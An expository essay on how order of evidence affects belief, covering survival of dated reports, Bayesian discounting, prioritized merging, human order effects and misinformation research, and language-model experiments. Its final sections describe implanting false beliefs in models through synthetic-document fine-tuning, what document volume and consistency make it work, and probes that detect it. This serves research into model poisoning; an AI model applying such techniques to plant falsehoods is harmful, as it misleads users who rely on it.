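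### How long a report stays true

Adding a date to an old report doesn't settle whether what it says is still true. Dean and Kanazawa (1988), in *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, point out that an agent that drops a belief only when it is certain the fact has changed may have to keep that belief indefinitely. They propose using statistics about how long facts of that kind usually last. In *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989), they develop this into a procedure for calculating whether something once true is still true later.

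A simple version needs three numbers. Let r be the probability that a report was right when its author wrote it, h the probability that the fact changes in any given year, and t the age of the report in years. If changes in different years are independent, the probability of no change in t years is (1 − h)^t, so

P(the report is still true) ≈ r(1 − h)^t

This ignores the chance that Lind left and later came back, and the chance that a report was wrong when it came out but has since become true. With r = 0.95 and some illustrative values of h, it gives:

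| Fact | h | 1 year old | 5 years old | 20 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's birthplace | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A firm's headquarters | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Who holds an office | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

More evidence about who held an office in the past barely raises the probability that they still hold it. If five careful newspapers raise r from 0.95 to 0.999, the probability that Lind is still chair five years later rises only from 0.31 to 0.33, and it would still be 0.33 if r were 1. The same newspapers would raise the probability that a reported birthplace is correct from 0.95 to 0.999.

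This affects how easily a later report should change a reader's mind. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a blog post published today favors the new one over the old one 4 to 1. For a birthplace, the probability of the old answer falls from 0.95 to 0.83, so the reader should keep it. For who holds an office, it falls from 0.31 to 0.10.

The same numbers can help a reader decide whether a conflict comes from a change or from a mistake, which the logic of revision and update doesn't address. Suppose two reports written t years apart disagree, and each had probability r of being right. Leaving aside the rarer cases that involve both a change and an error, there are two probabilities to compare:

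- The fact changed and both reports were right: r²[1 − (1 − h)^t]
- The fact stayed the same and one report was wrong: 2r(1 − r)(1 − h)^t

For two reports about a chair written five years apart, these are 0.61 and 0.03, so a change is about 20 times as likely as an error. If the reports are a month apart, they are about 0.017 and 0.093, so an error is more than five times as likely as a change. For a birthplace, the first number is always zero.

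The assumption that h is constant is only roughly right. A chair with a fixed four-year term is much more likely to leave at the end of it than in the middle. Long service can also be evidence that h is low. Suppose half of companies replace their chair with probability 0.05 each year, and the other half with probability 0.35. A new chair at a random company has a 0.44 chance of lasting five years. A chair who has already served for ten years has a 0.76 chance of lasting another five, because the company almost certainly has the lower replacement rate.

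### When it is right to discount old evidence

Researchers of perception and decision-making have worked on a similar problem, in which someone watches a stream of events and has to predict the next one. Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, compare two Bayesian learners that predict whether the next stimulus will repeat the last one. The first assumes the probability of a repetition is unknown but fixed. The second assumes this probability stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α, and otherwise takes a new random value.

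The first learner gives every observation equal weight, so its estimate settles down and becomes more accurate. The second keeps reacting to recent runs of repetitions. Yu and Cohen show that its predictions approximately follow a simple rule:

P_new ≈ ½(1 − α) + ⅓αx + ⅔αP_old

Here x is 1 if the latest trial was a repetition and 0 if it wasn't. Each observation's influence is multiplied by about ⅔α per trial, so the learner should forget faster when the world changes faster. This update is much like the toy rule from the introduction with a fixed η. A recency effect can therefore be close to optimal in a changing world, even for a learner who follows Bayes' rule exactly. The approximation gets worse as α approaches 1, where changes become so rare that old observations should count for almost as much as new ones.

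When the world doesn't change, discounting older evidence wastes information. Suppose a thousand independent measurements of the strength of gravity all have the same typical error. Averaging them divides the variance of the error by 1,000. The toy rule with η = 0.1 never divides it by more than about 19, because the weights of older measurements shrink toward zero. Its estimate is therefore only about as precise as an average of 19 measurements.

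People seem to waste evidence in this way. Yu and Cohen reanalyzed an experiment in which people pressed buttons to distinguish a small "o" from a large "O". The sequence was random, so recent trials did not help predict the next one. People still responded faster when a stimulus continued a recent pattern, and this effect was as strong in the second half of the session as in the first. They behaved as though the probabilities changed about once every four trials. In *Resource-Rational Account of Sequential Effects in Human Prediction* (2022), people's predictions also kept leaning toward recent stimuli, although the probability was fixed.

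The opposite mistake is to keep all past evidence at full weight. *Quantifying decision-making in dynamic, continuously evolving environments* discusses a widely used decision model that does this, and describes it as inappropriate for a task in which old evidence should gradually count for less.

Bayesian change-point detection deals with both mistakes by making the discount depend on how often changes happen. If there are two possible answers, and the truth switches between them with probability h before each new observation, a Bayesian first makes the adjustment

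p ← (1 − h)p + h(1 − p)

and then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio as usual. With h = 0, the first step does nothing, and the order of the evidence makes no difference. With h = 0.2, the adjustment never leaves p above 0.8, however much evidence came before. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives a model of this kind, in which evidence leaks away while beliefs are weak and builds up only to a limit when they are strong. People's decisions in two different tasks were consistent with it.

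Unlike the survival formula, this adjustment allows for returns to the old value, so it suits a country where two parties alternate in government better than it suits a company chair. If the probability of a switch is 0.2 a year and r = 0.95, the party named in a five-year-old report has a 0.53 probability of being in power now, compared with 0.31 if returns are impossible.

Whether earlier evidence should be discounted depends on how often the fact in question changes. A rate of forgetting that works well for company chairs would be far too fast for birthplaces and the law of gravity. But ordinary training doesn't adjust the learning rate according to whether a sentence is about an office or a birthplace.

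A learner could, in principle, estimate the rate of change itself. Yu and Cohen simulated one that used gradient descent to adjust its estimate of α after each prediction error. It generally got close to the true value within a few thousand trials, but when the sequence was completely random, it took around 50,000 trials to learn that past observations didn't help predict the next one. A model that learned separate rates for many kinds of facts would also need to know when its observations took place, which an undated document doesn't tell it.

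### Ranking reports by reliability

For facts that don't change, Delgrande and colleagues argue against giving priority to the latest report. They propose ranking reports by reliability instead, an approach called prioritized merging. Iterated revision operators are then a special case in which the reader treats each report as more reliable than everything that came before it.

Linear merging is the simplest method when no two reports have the same rank. The reader goes through the reports from most to least reliable, accepting each claim that is consistent with those already accepted and skipping the rest. Suppose three reports about the same day arrive in this order: the company register names Lind as chair, a newspaper reports that the firm is moving to Oslo, and a blog names Okafor as chair.

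| Step | If the latest report ranks highest | If the most reliable source ranks highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept the blog: Okafor is chair | Accept the register: Lind is chair |
| 2 | Accept the newspaper: the firm is moving | Accept the newspaper: the firm is moving |
| 3 | Skip the register | Skip the blog |
| Result | Okafor is chair and the firm is moving | Lind is chair and the firm is moving |

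The reliability ranking gives the same result for all six orders of arrival, but under the arrival ranking the chair is the person named in the register or the blog, whichever arrived later.

Delgrande and colleagues show that most of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates (DP1, DP3 and DP4) still follow from plausible assumptions about merging under this interpretation. The exception is DP2, the postulate that the latest information takes precedence. In terms of reliability, DP2 requires a reader who rejects part of a report to reject all of it. If the blog had reported that Okafor is chair and that the firm is hiring, a reader who trusted the register about Lind would also have to ignore the hiring news. Treating the blog's statement as two separate claims avoids this.

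Reports can also have equal rank. Suppose two newspapers name Okafor as chair and an equally reliable one names Lind. One of the methods that Delgrande and colleagues discuss keeps as many reports as possible, so the result is Okafor. Another supports only the conclusion that the chair is either Lind or Okafor.

Strict ranking is less convincing when many weaker sources disagree with a stronger one. Under linear merging, no number of newspapers can outweigh the register. Under Bayesian updating, however, if the register favors Lind 100 to 1 and four independent newspapers each favor Okafor 4 to 1, the combined evidence favors Okafor 256 to 100. Delgrande and colleagues recognize that priorities could be less strict, so that enough reports at one level could outweigh a report at the level above, but they leave this for later work.

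Prioritized merging assumes that facts don't change, but it can handle changing facts if each sentence includes a date. "Lind was chair in 2019" and "Okafor was chair in 2024" are consistent, so a reader can accept both, whichever source ranks higher. The reader might also include a low-ranked assumption that whoever was chair in 2019 still was in 2024, which the 2024 report would override. Without that report, nothing would conflict with the assumption, so the reader would accept it and name Lind, although the survival formula gives a probability of only 0.31 that Lind was still chair. Prioritized merging therefore can't identify an outdated report unless another report conflicts with it.

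### When training order is a fair proxy for date

The most serious practical objection to this view is that it depends on information that is often missing. Many web pages have no date, or show only when their layout last changed. A source's reliability is even harder to measure. Training order may then be the only evidence available, and how good it is depends on how the developer arranged the data.

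Suppose two undated articles from equally good sources disagree about who chairs a company, with one naming Okafor and the other naming someone else, and a reader knows that the company has changed its chair once. Let q be the probability that the article that comes later in training is also the more recent one. If the article naming Okafor comes later in training, and there is no other evidence, the probability that Okafor is the current chair is q.

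If the developer shuffled the data, q is 0.5 and the order is worthless as evidence, while perfect sorting by date makes q 1. If the developer sorted pages by when a web crawler collected them, q falls in between, because new collections still contain old pages. If this kind of sorting puts four pairs out of five in the right order, coming later favors Okafor 4 to 1. That is useful evidence, but one good newspaper report could cancel it out.

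Even perfect sorting shows only which article is newer, not by how much, so it helps less in telling a change from a mistake. Which article is newer doesn't matter for a birthplace unless newer articles tend to be more accurate.

Training order can also be misleading. A developer might pretrain a model on the recent web and then fine-tune it on a newly digitized newspaper archive from the 1950s. The archive comes last in training but describes the earliest period. A reader who could see the dates should ignore the order. Even if the order agreed with the dates, using both would count the same evidence twice.

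The case for treating order as a sign of reliability is weaker. Developers often choose later training text more carefully than they choose web pages, and they also make corrections late in training. But implanted falsehoods and an attacker's fine-tuning also come late. A text's place in the last stage is evidence of its quality only if whoever controlled that stage was trying to make the model more accurate and was able to.

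Training order is a fair proxy for date when the developer arranged the text roughly by date, the text itself contains no better evidence of when it was written, and the fact in question can change. Updating a model every year with that year's news nearly meets these conditions for facts such as who holds an office or sports results. The same update could contain a hoax about someone's birthplace, but a birthplace doesn't change, so the hoax's late position would be no reason to believe it.

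The size of a recency effect in the weights depends on the training settings, not on q or h, so it doesn't reflect these distinctions. To use order as evidence, a model would have to retain some trace of when it learned each thing, and apply it to some kinds of facts but not others. Experiments can test whether models retain such a trace.

When order isn't a fair proxy and there are no dates, the model should be uncertain. A model trained on two undated, shuffled articles of equal quality has no good reason to choose between Lind and Okafor. If it has evidence that the chair changed, it can answer that both have held the post and that it is uncertain which one holds it now.

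## What order does to human judgment, and whether it is an error

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read students a list of words describing a person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse order. Those who heard "intelligent" first tended to imagine an able person with some faults, while those who heard "envious" first tended to imagine someone whose faults hindered their abilities. This is a primacy effect, in which the same information has more weight when it comes earlier. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* lists later studies of order effects in persuasion, jury decisions, the formation of stereotypes and several other areas.

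The four views imply different answers to whether Asch's students made a mistake. If order should make no difference, at least one group was wrong. If the latest information should win, the students were wrong to favor the earlier words. Someone who thinks established beliefs should resist change might defend the students, since a first impression is a kind of belief. And if order is only evidence, whether they made a mistake depends on what they took the order to mean. People often mention what they think is most important first, so a listener could reasonably pay more attention to the opening words.

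Asch thought that the first words changed the meaning of the later ones. "Critical" may suggest good judgment in an intelligent person and hostility in an envious one. This explains the effect but doesn't justify it, because someone who has heard all six words has the same traits to interpret, whatever order they came in.

### The belief-adjustment model

Other experiments found recency effects, and in 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain when to expect each. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, give its main equation:

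S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

Here S_k is the person's belief after k pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. s(x_k) is how strong they judge the latest piece, R is the reference point they compare it with, and w_k is the weight they give it. When people evaluate evidence for and against a claim, R is 0, and opposing evidence has a negative strength. When they estimate a quantity, R is their current belief, and the equation becomes a running average.

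The weight depends on what the person already believes:

- For opposing evidence, w_k = αS_{k−1}
- For supporting evidence, w_k = β(1 − S_{k−1})

The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence. Under the contrast assumption, the same piece of disconfirming information has a greater impact on someone with a stronger belief (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*).

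Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.5 that Lind is chair, has full sensitivity (α = β = 1), and reads one report for Lind and one against, each with strength 0.6.

| Order of the reports | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| For Lind, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against Lind, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

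The second report has more influence in both cases. With full sensitivity, the two final beliefs differ by the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the reader believed at the start.

Under Bayes' rule, a report that moves a reader from 0.5 to 0.8 favors Lind 4 to 1, so an equally strong report against Lind should bring the reader back to 0.5. In the model, the reader instead drops to 0.32, as though the second report favored Okafor 8.5 to 1.

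If all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect, because each supporting report multiplies the reader's remaining doubt, 1 − S, by 1 − βs, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. With full sensitivity and equally strong reports, the model is the same as the introduction's toy rule, with η as the strength of each report.

The calculation above is for a person who gives a judgment after each item. Someone who gives a single judgment at the end may start from the first item and adjust once for the rest combined, which favors the first item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this only when the items are simple enough to hold in mind together. With complicated evidence, people have to adjust their beliefs as they go, even if nobody asks for an opinion until the end.

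In a long series, people get tired or settle into a view, so α and β fall. If the reader's sensitivity had dropped to 0.5 by the second report, they would finish at 0.56 when the supporting report came first and 0.44 when it came last, which is a primacy effect. For mixed evidence, the model's predictions are:

| Evidence | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
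| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |

### What later tests found

The prediction of recency for short, mixed series has held up fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and a stronger effect when the conflicting items differed more in strength. Training people to understand the task didn't remove the effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) also found recency among auditors, whose work involves evaluating evidence in sequence.

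Experiments on learning causes have had less consistent results. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes an experiment in which people judged how well a symptom predicted a disease. The symptom was a good predictor in one block of cases and a poor one in the other, and people rated it more highly when the good block came last. A similar experiment by Yates and Curley in 1986 found the opposite effect, primacy. Experiments on perception also conflict, with some finding that people favor early evidence and others late evidence. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2020) propose a single framework to explain both.

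The belief-adjustment model can also mispredict the direction of a belief change. When R is 0, it predicts that any evidence against a claim will lower belief in it. But Craig McKenzie and colleagues found in 2002 that hearing a weak case for one side of a dispute could make people more confident in the other side. A modeler can accommodate this by raising R, so that a weak case counts against the side making it, but the model then rules out fewer outcomes.

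White and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in four experiments with 868 people, in which they put pairs of questions into workplace opinion surveys. People's ratings of the second item in a pair contrasted more with the first when they had rated the first than when they had only read it. An earlier analysis had concluded that, under fairly mild assumptions, the belief-adjustment model couldn't predict this kind of effect. White and colleagues then formulated the model in a different way that broadly fitted their results. They acknowledge that the model needs tighter restrictions, and note that some researchers choose between its adding and averaging forms according to which fits better. The model is therefore most convincing where its predictions came before the data, as they did for recency with mixed evidence.

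### Misinformation that survives a correction

People also keep using information after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The best-known demonstration is *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994). Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When participants then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many still mentioned the flammable materials. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that this happens even when people demonstrably remember the correction, or when someone has warned them beforehand that misinformation persists.

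The lasting influence of corrected misinformation differs from Asch's order effect because a correction refers to an earlier claim, so putting it first would turn it into a warning. Reversing Asch's list of traits changes only the order of the information. Researchers instead compare people who read the misinformation and the correction with people who read only the misinformation and people who read neither. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually makes people rely on the misinformation less, but often still more than people who never saw it.

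Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected vary widely. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 people, measured effects in d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. It estimated that corrections reduced the effect of misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 and that 0.75 to 1.06 remained. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a remaining correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. Both support the claim that corrections are incomplete on average, but they disagree about whether the remaining influence is large or very small.

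A recent dispute shows that the measured effect of corrections depends on the comparison used. Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis of misinformation about science combined the benefit of corrections with the remaining influence of misinformation, which it counted as negative. The result was a d of 0.19, not significantly different from zero. Butler and colleagues objected that this pooled two distinct effects. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answer that zero on their measure means that as much misinformation remains as the corrections remove, not that corrections do nothing. The benefit of corrections on its own was 0.39.

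They also had a statistical reason for combining the two. Only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects, and the published results looked biased in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections may be reluctant to publish corrections that failed, while those who study persistence may be reluctant to publish misinformation that faded. This bias makes the separate estimates less trustworthy, but the combined number is still not a good measure of whether corrections work.

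The effect may also depend on what people are judging. *Did he or didn't he?* tested impressions of people in three experiments, and the combined results gave no conclusive evidence of continued influence. The estimate for inferences was positive, but its confidence interval just included zero, so a modest effect remains possible.

### Why corrections fall short

Johnson and Seifert found that participants who read a correction immediately relied on the misinformation just as much as those who read it later, even though they had less time to make inferences from it. This counts against one early explanation of why people keep relying on corrected misinformation, that they fail to track down everything they inferred from it before the correction arrived. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after a delay. Both results could hold if a delay of a few messages in one sitting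 matters less than the longer delays in some other studies.

Alternatively, people may store the correction but fail to retrieve it. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes several ways this could happen. Someone might remember the claim about flammable materials without the tag that marks it as false, or confuse the source of the claim with the source of the correction. Repeating the claim to deny it could also make it more familiar. This would help explain why Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective when people had encountered the misinformation several times.

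Another account is that people fail to integrate the correction. They build a causal story of the fire, and removing the flammable materials leaves a gap, so they go back to the old cause when a question requires one. If so, a replacement cause should help, and Johnson and Seifert found that it did. Their *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* also tested whether discredited information has more influence when it explains the event than when it is only mentioned. McIlhiney, Gignac and colleagues (2023), in *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation*, describe the failures as problems with updating memory and suppressing the old answer. These accounts could both be right, since a gap in the story gives people a reason to retrieve the old claim.

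Both accounts treat continued influence as a failure. A third possibility is that people reasonably doubt the correction. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 0.2 probability that carelessness caused the fire, and the message about flammable materials raises it to 0.67. Once they have read the correction, they think there is an 0.8 probability that it is right and the original message was worthless. Their belief should then be

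0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.67 ≈ 0.29

This is higher than the 0.2 of someone who never saw the message, but the reader has made no mistake. People can remember a correction without believing it, so good memory for it doesn't rule this explanation out.

The evidence for rational distrust is mixed. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original misinformation, and less well when the original source was credible, as the account predicts. But Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, varied the reliability of the correction's source and found that it mattered only for people who had received an "inoculation", a preparation meant to help them resist misinformation. They also found that people's reliance on the misinformation was related to how much they believed it, not to how much they believed the retraction.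 Distrust therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking each participant how likely the correction is to be right, then comparing their later answers with a calculation like the one above. Any reliance beyond the calculated amount would be an error by the participant's own standards.

### Belief perseverance

Belief perseverance is a separate phenomenon in which people keep a conclusion after the evidence that led to it has been discredited. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false scores. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the scores in advance. People given high scores still rated their own ability more highly than people given low scores did.

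In the warehouse experiments, people kept using the retracted claim. In this experiment, people could fully accept that their score was fake and still believe they were good at the task. One explanation is that they had meanwhile thought of other reasons for the score, such as being a good judge of character, and still believed these after the correction. *Debunking* offers some support for this, because it found that misinformation persisted more when people had come up with reasons to believe it.

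Losing one reason for a belief doesn't always require giving the belief up, so an individual in the experiment might have been justified in keeping theirs. The difference between the groups is harder to defend. The scores had nothing to do with ability, so the high scorers weren't better at the task on average. They had probably searched harder for flattering reasons, much like the people in Kelly's example who look for flaws only in studies they disagree with.

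Chan and Albarracin pooled studies of belief perseverance with studies of debunking and continued influence, so their estimates of continued influence don't measure the warehouse effect alone.

### When an order effect is an error

Order can carry information, so an order effect doesn't prove that someone has reasoned badly. White and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 50 percent of people called Bill Clinton honest when that question came first, and 57 percent did when it followed one about Al Gore. Gore's figure was 68 percent when his question came first and 60 percent when it came second. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows that a Bayesian model can produce such effects if respondents already believe that the answers to the two questions are correlated.

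This defense can be too easy, however. White and colleagues point out that a probability model can fit an order effect by conditioning on the order, so that P(A and B | order 1) differs from P(A and B | order 2). Without separate evidence about what people thought the order meant, this describes the effect but doesn't justify it.

The possibility that the world has changed is a better excuse for recency. Experiments on causal learning usually show participants a positive relationship between a cause and an effect in one half of the cases and a negative one in the other, so the average is zero. Someone who sees the negative half last and then gives a negative answer may have miscalculated the average, or may think the relationship changed and be describing how it is now. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by asking about both the average and the current relationship, and by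 telling some participants that a computer had shuffled the cases. People who were only allowing for change should then stop favoring the recent cases, though Yu and Cohen's results with random sequences suggest that they would find this difficult.

Limited memory is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because a reader needs only their current odds to update on the next independent report about a fixed question. The reader in the worked example remembered enough but changed the odds incorrectly.

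Limited attention is a better excuse, particularly for primacy in a long series, because the twentieth report is unlikely to change a reader's conclusion much and reading it carefully takes effort. An experiment could test this by keeping all the reports in view and paying people for accuracy. If primacy then disappeared, people had probably been saving effort, which can be sensible even when it makes their answers slightly worse. If primacy remained, this explanation would be less plausible.

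Order effects are hardest to excuse when they depend on how often someone asks for an opinion. According to the belief-adjustment model, people who read the same simple items in the same order can show recency if they give a judgment after each item, and primacy if they give one only at the end. The dates, the sources and the state of the world are the same in both cases, so if the final judgments differ on average, they can't all be the right response to the evidence. White and colleagues' surveys support the general point that giving a rating changes later ratings, although their items were separate questions, not evidence about a single claim.

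### Order and retraction within a prompt

The closest experiments on language models put conflicting documents in a prompt. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and about 15,000 web documents that argued for one answer or the other. The documents came without publication dates or source addresses. Naphade gave models one document on each side and varied which came first. Models were more likely to keep their original answer when the document that agreed with it came first. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5 percent.

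This primacy effect is small, and repetition seems to be a bigger problem. When every document opposed a model's original answer, several paraphrases of one document changed the answer more often than the same number of distinct documents did (76.5 versus 67.6 percent for the small model DeepSeek-R1-8B). A reader who recognized the paraphrases as copies would give them little extra weight.

Retraction within a prompt produces a different pattern from the warehouse fire. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if no one had priority, the one with the highest score. The models first chose correctly every time. The prompt then withdrew the claim that candidate B had priority. The models correctly switched in 93.1 percent of cases when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept B in only 46.7 percent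 of cases when B had the highest score.

People in the warehouse experiments kept using a claim after it was withdrawn, whereas these models often dropped a conclusion that still had good support. The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason for an answer as grounds to change it. Letting them write a short explanation first raised the 46.7 percent figure to 74.5 percent. The pattern didn't hold on one of the other three tasks, where the models did worse when the answer needed to change.

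Neither study shows how training order affects a model's beliefs. When a prompt contains two documents, the model can use both as it answers, but only the effect on the weights remains from a document seen much earlier in training. Naphade's models also had the same weights whichever document came first, so the 3.5 percent difference comes from how they process a prompt. A model could therefore favor the first document in a prompt and still favor whatever it was trained on last.

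The retraction study fine-tuned five of the models, but it trained them to handle retractions in a prompt, not to learn conflicting facts about the world. To measure the effect of training order, an experimenter has to train copies of one model on the same texts in different orders and then question them without those texts in the prompt.

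## When later training prevails over earlier knowledge

A literature search found no experiment of this kind with contradictory texts. Researchers have usually run simpler experiments that train a finished model further on false claims contradicting what it learned earlier. The false claim always comes last in these experiments, and the model often adopts it. This may be because the claim comes last, because so much of the further training text supports it, or because it was already fairly plausible to the model.

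Only the first explanation would mean that models follow a rule of favoring the latest information. If the outcome depends on the amount of text, models behave more as if they were counting reports. If it depends on plausibility, they resist change roughly as defenders of entrenchment recommend.

### Implanting 24 false claims

The most thorough study is by Slocum and colleagues, who used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant 24 false claims. They sorted the claims into four classes by expected difficulty. The first two classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

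| Class | Example of a false claim | What earlier training contains |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Text about what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
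| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that rules it out |

Only the last three classes set later training against earlier knowledge. The first is a useful comparison, because the model has nothing to overwrite.

For each claim, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. This partly answers the complaint that an edit leaves its consequences unspecified. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. A second model then listed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them, and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens.

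Slocum and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, usually on one claim at a time. For comparison, they also tried to implant the claims with the best of 20 persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a mechanistic editing method.

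Fine-tuned models used most of the implanted claims in tasks that depended on them only indirectly. The belief about gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompted models also did well on these tasks, but AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest.

When the researchers warned the models about false training, prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it. In the debates, fine-tuned models often argued back and cited supporting details from the invented world. The researchers also asked an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It passed the simple tests but did poorly when told to scrutinize its reasoning, so the fine-tuned models were probably not just pretending.

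If a model still had good evidence for the truth but failed to use it, longer reasoning should help. Slocum and colleagues tested this by implanting six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They varied the length of its reasoning up to 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself, and found almost no effect on its answers. In one case, the model wrote that the usual advice was to bake cakes at 350 °F but still chose 450 °F.

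Egregious claims were the main exception. As with the claim about gravity, models gave them up much more easily when asked to criticize them.

### Two kinds of truth probe

A model could learn to repeat a claim while its activations still represented the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with two kinds of probe.

The standard probe was a classifier trained to tell true from false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, using activations from a middle layer of the model as it processed them. It was then applied to pairs of statements, one expressing the implanted claim and the other the truth. An implant counted as successful if the probe labeled the implanted claim true and the truth false. Implants usually succeeded, except with the most egregious claims.

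That result is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the standard probe also classified the claim as true in prompted models, which then dropped it when challenged. The probe may detect what a model is treating as true for the moment, which may differ from what it would keep asserting under challenge.

The adversarial probe was a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe could therefore use any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. In a blog post on the work, Anthropic explains that an accurate probe would suggest that the model's representations "know" the facts even if its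 behavior doesn't show this.

The 20 implanted truths are a control. Without them, a probe could do well by detecting that a statement came from synthetic documents or that the model had learned it recently.

This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Those three matter most here because the earlier training data contained text that contradicted them. Later training had made them indistinguishable, at least to a linear probe, from what the model had learned in the normal way. When the researchers left out the true implants, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, but still not all of them.

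The model may still believe a claim that the probe flags. Slocum and colleagues analyzed one adversarial probe and found that it relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe might have been responding to how the documents were written.

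### How much text it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents to see how much text it takes to implant a belief. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. With 10,000 documents, models did well on direct questions about the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff. Results for egregious claims kept improving with more documents.

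Twenty million tokens is only 1/125,000 of what Fabre and colleagues used to pretrain their much smaller models. The more relevant comparison is with the number of earlier documents that supported the true claim, which the study didn't count. There may be few web pages about Dustin Johnson's plans for 2022, but there are a great many cake recipes. If a few thousand synthetic documents can outweigh all those recipes, coming last probably helps. Emphasis could also contribute, because a recipe mentions the oven temperature once in passing, while a synthetic document is written to stress it.

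Repetition can replace some of the variety. For the more plausible claims, 2,000 documents repeated about twenty times worked roughly as well as 40,000 different ones over the same number of training steps. For one egregious claim, using the smaller, repeated set reduced how often the model expressed the claim in answer to open questions from 80 to 50 percent. Variety mattered more for questions that depended on a claim indirectly. On these, paraphrases of a single description worked much less well than varied documents, though they were almost as good for direct questions.

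Repeating documents adds no evidence, so its success suggests that the amount of training matters separately from the amount of evidence. Longer training can also compensate for a smaller change to the weights. When Slocum and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to a very small adjustment to the weights, one pass through the documents did much worse than usual, but ten passes worked well.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot during pretraining, and found that how often a fact appeared couldn't alone explain the pattern. When the fact first appeared may also have mattered. The model learned the highest percentage of facts in the last 20,000 steps, which is suggestive, but the analysis covered learning facts in general, not choosing between contradictory ones.

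### Consistency and apparent credibility

The content of the documents mattered too. Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents. Some were vague, contradicted the invented world, or still had placeholders instead of names. They then had another model revise different features separately. Making the documents consistent and more direct in their support for the claim helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less.

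*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on models trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. One model with 86 million weights showed a modest preference for the truth. It gave 59 percent of the probability to the correct answer and the rest to all the errors that the data generator could produce. But the preference disappeared in every condition tested where the incorrect answers all followed a single coherent rule, whatever the model's size. Making errors more predictable also put the truth at a disadvantage in models of up to three billion weights.

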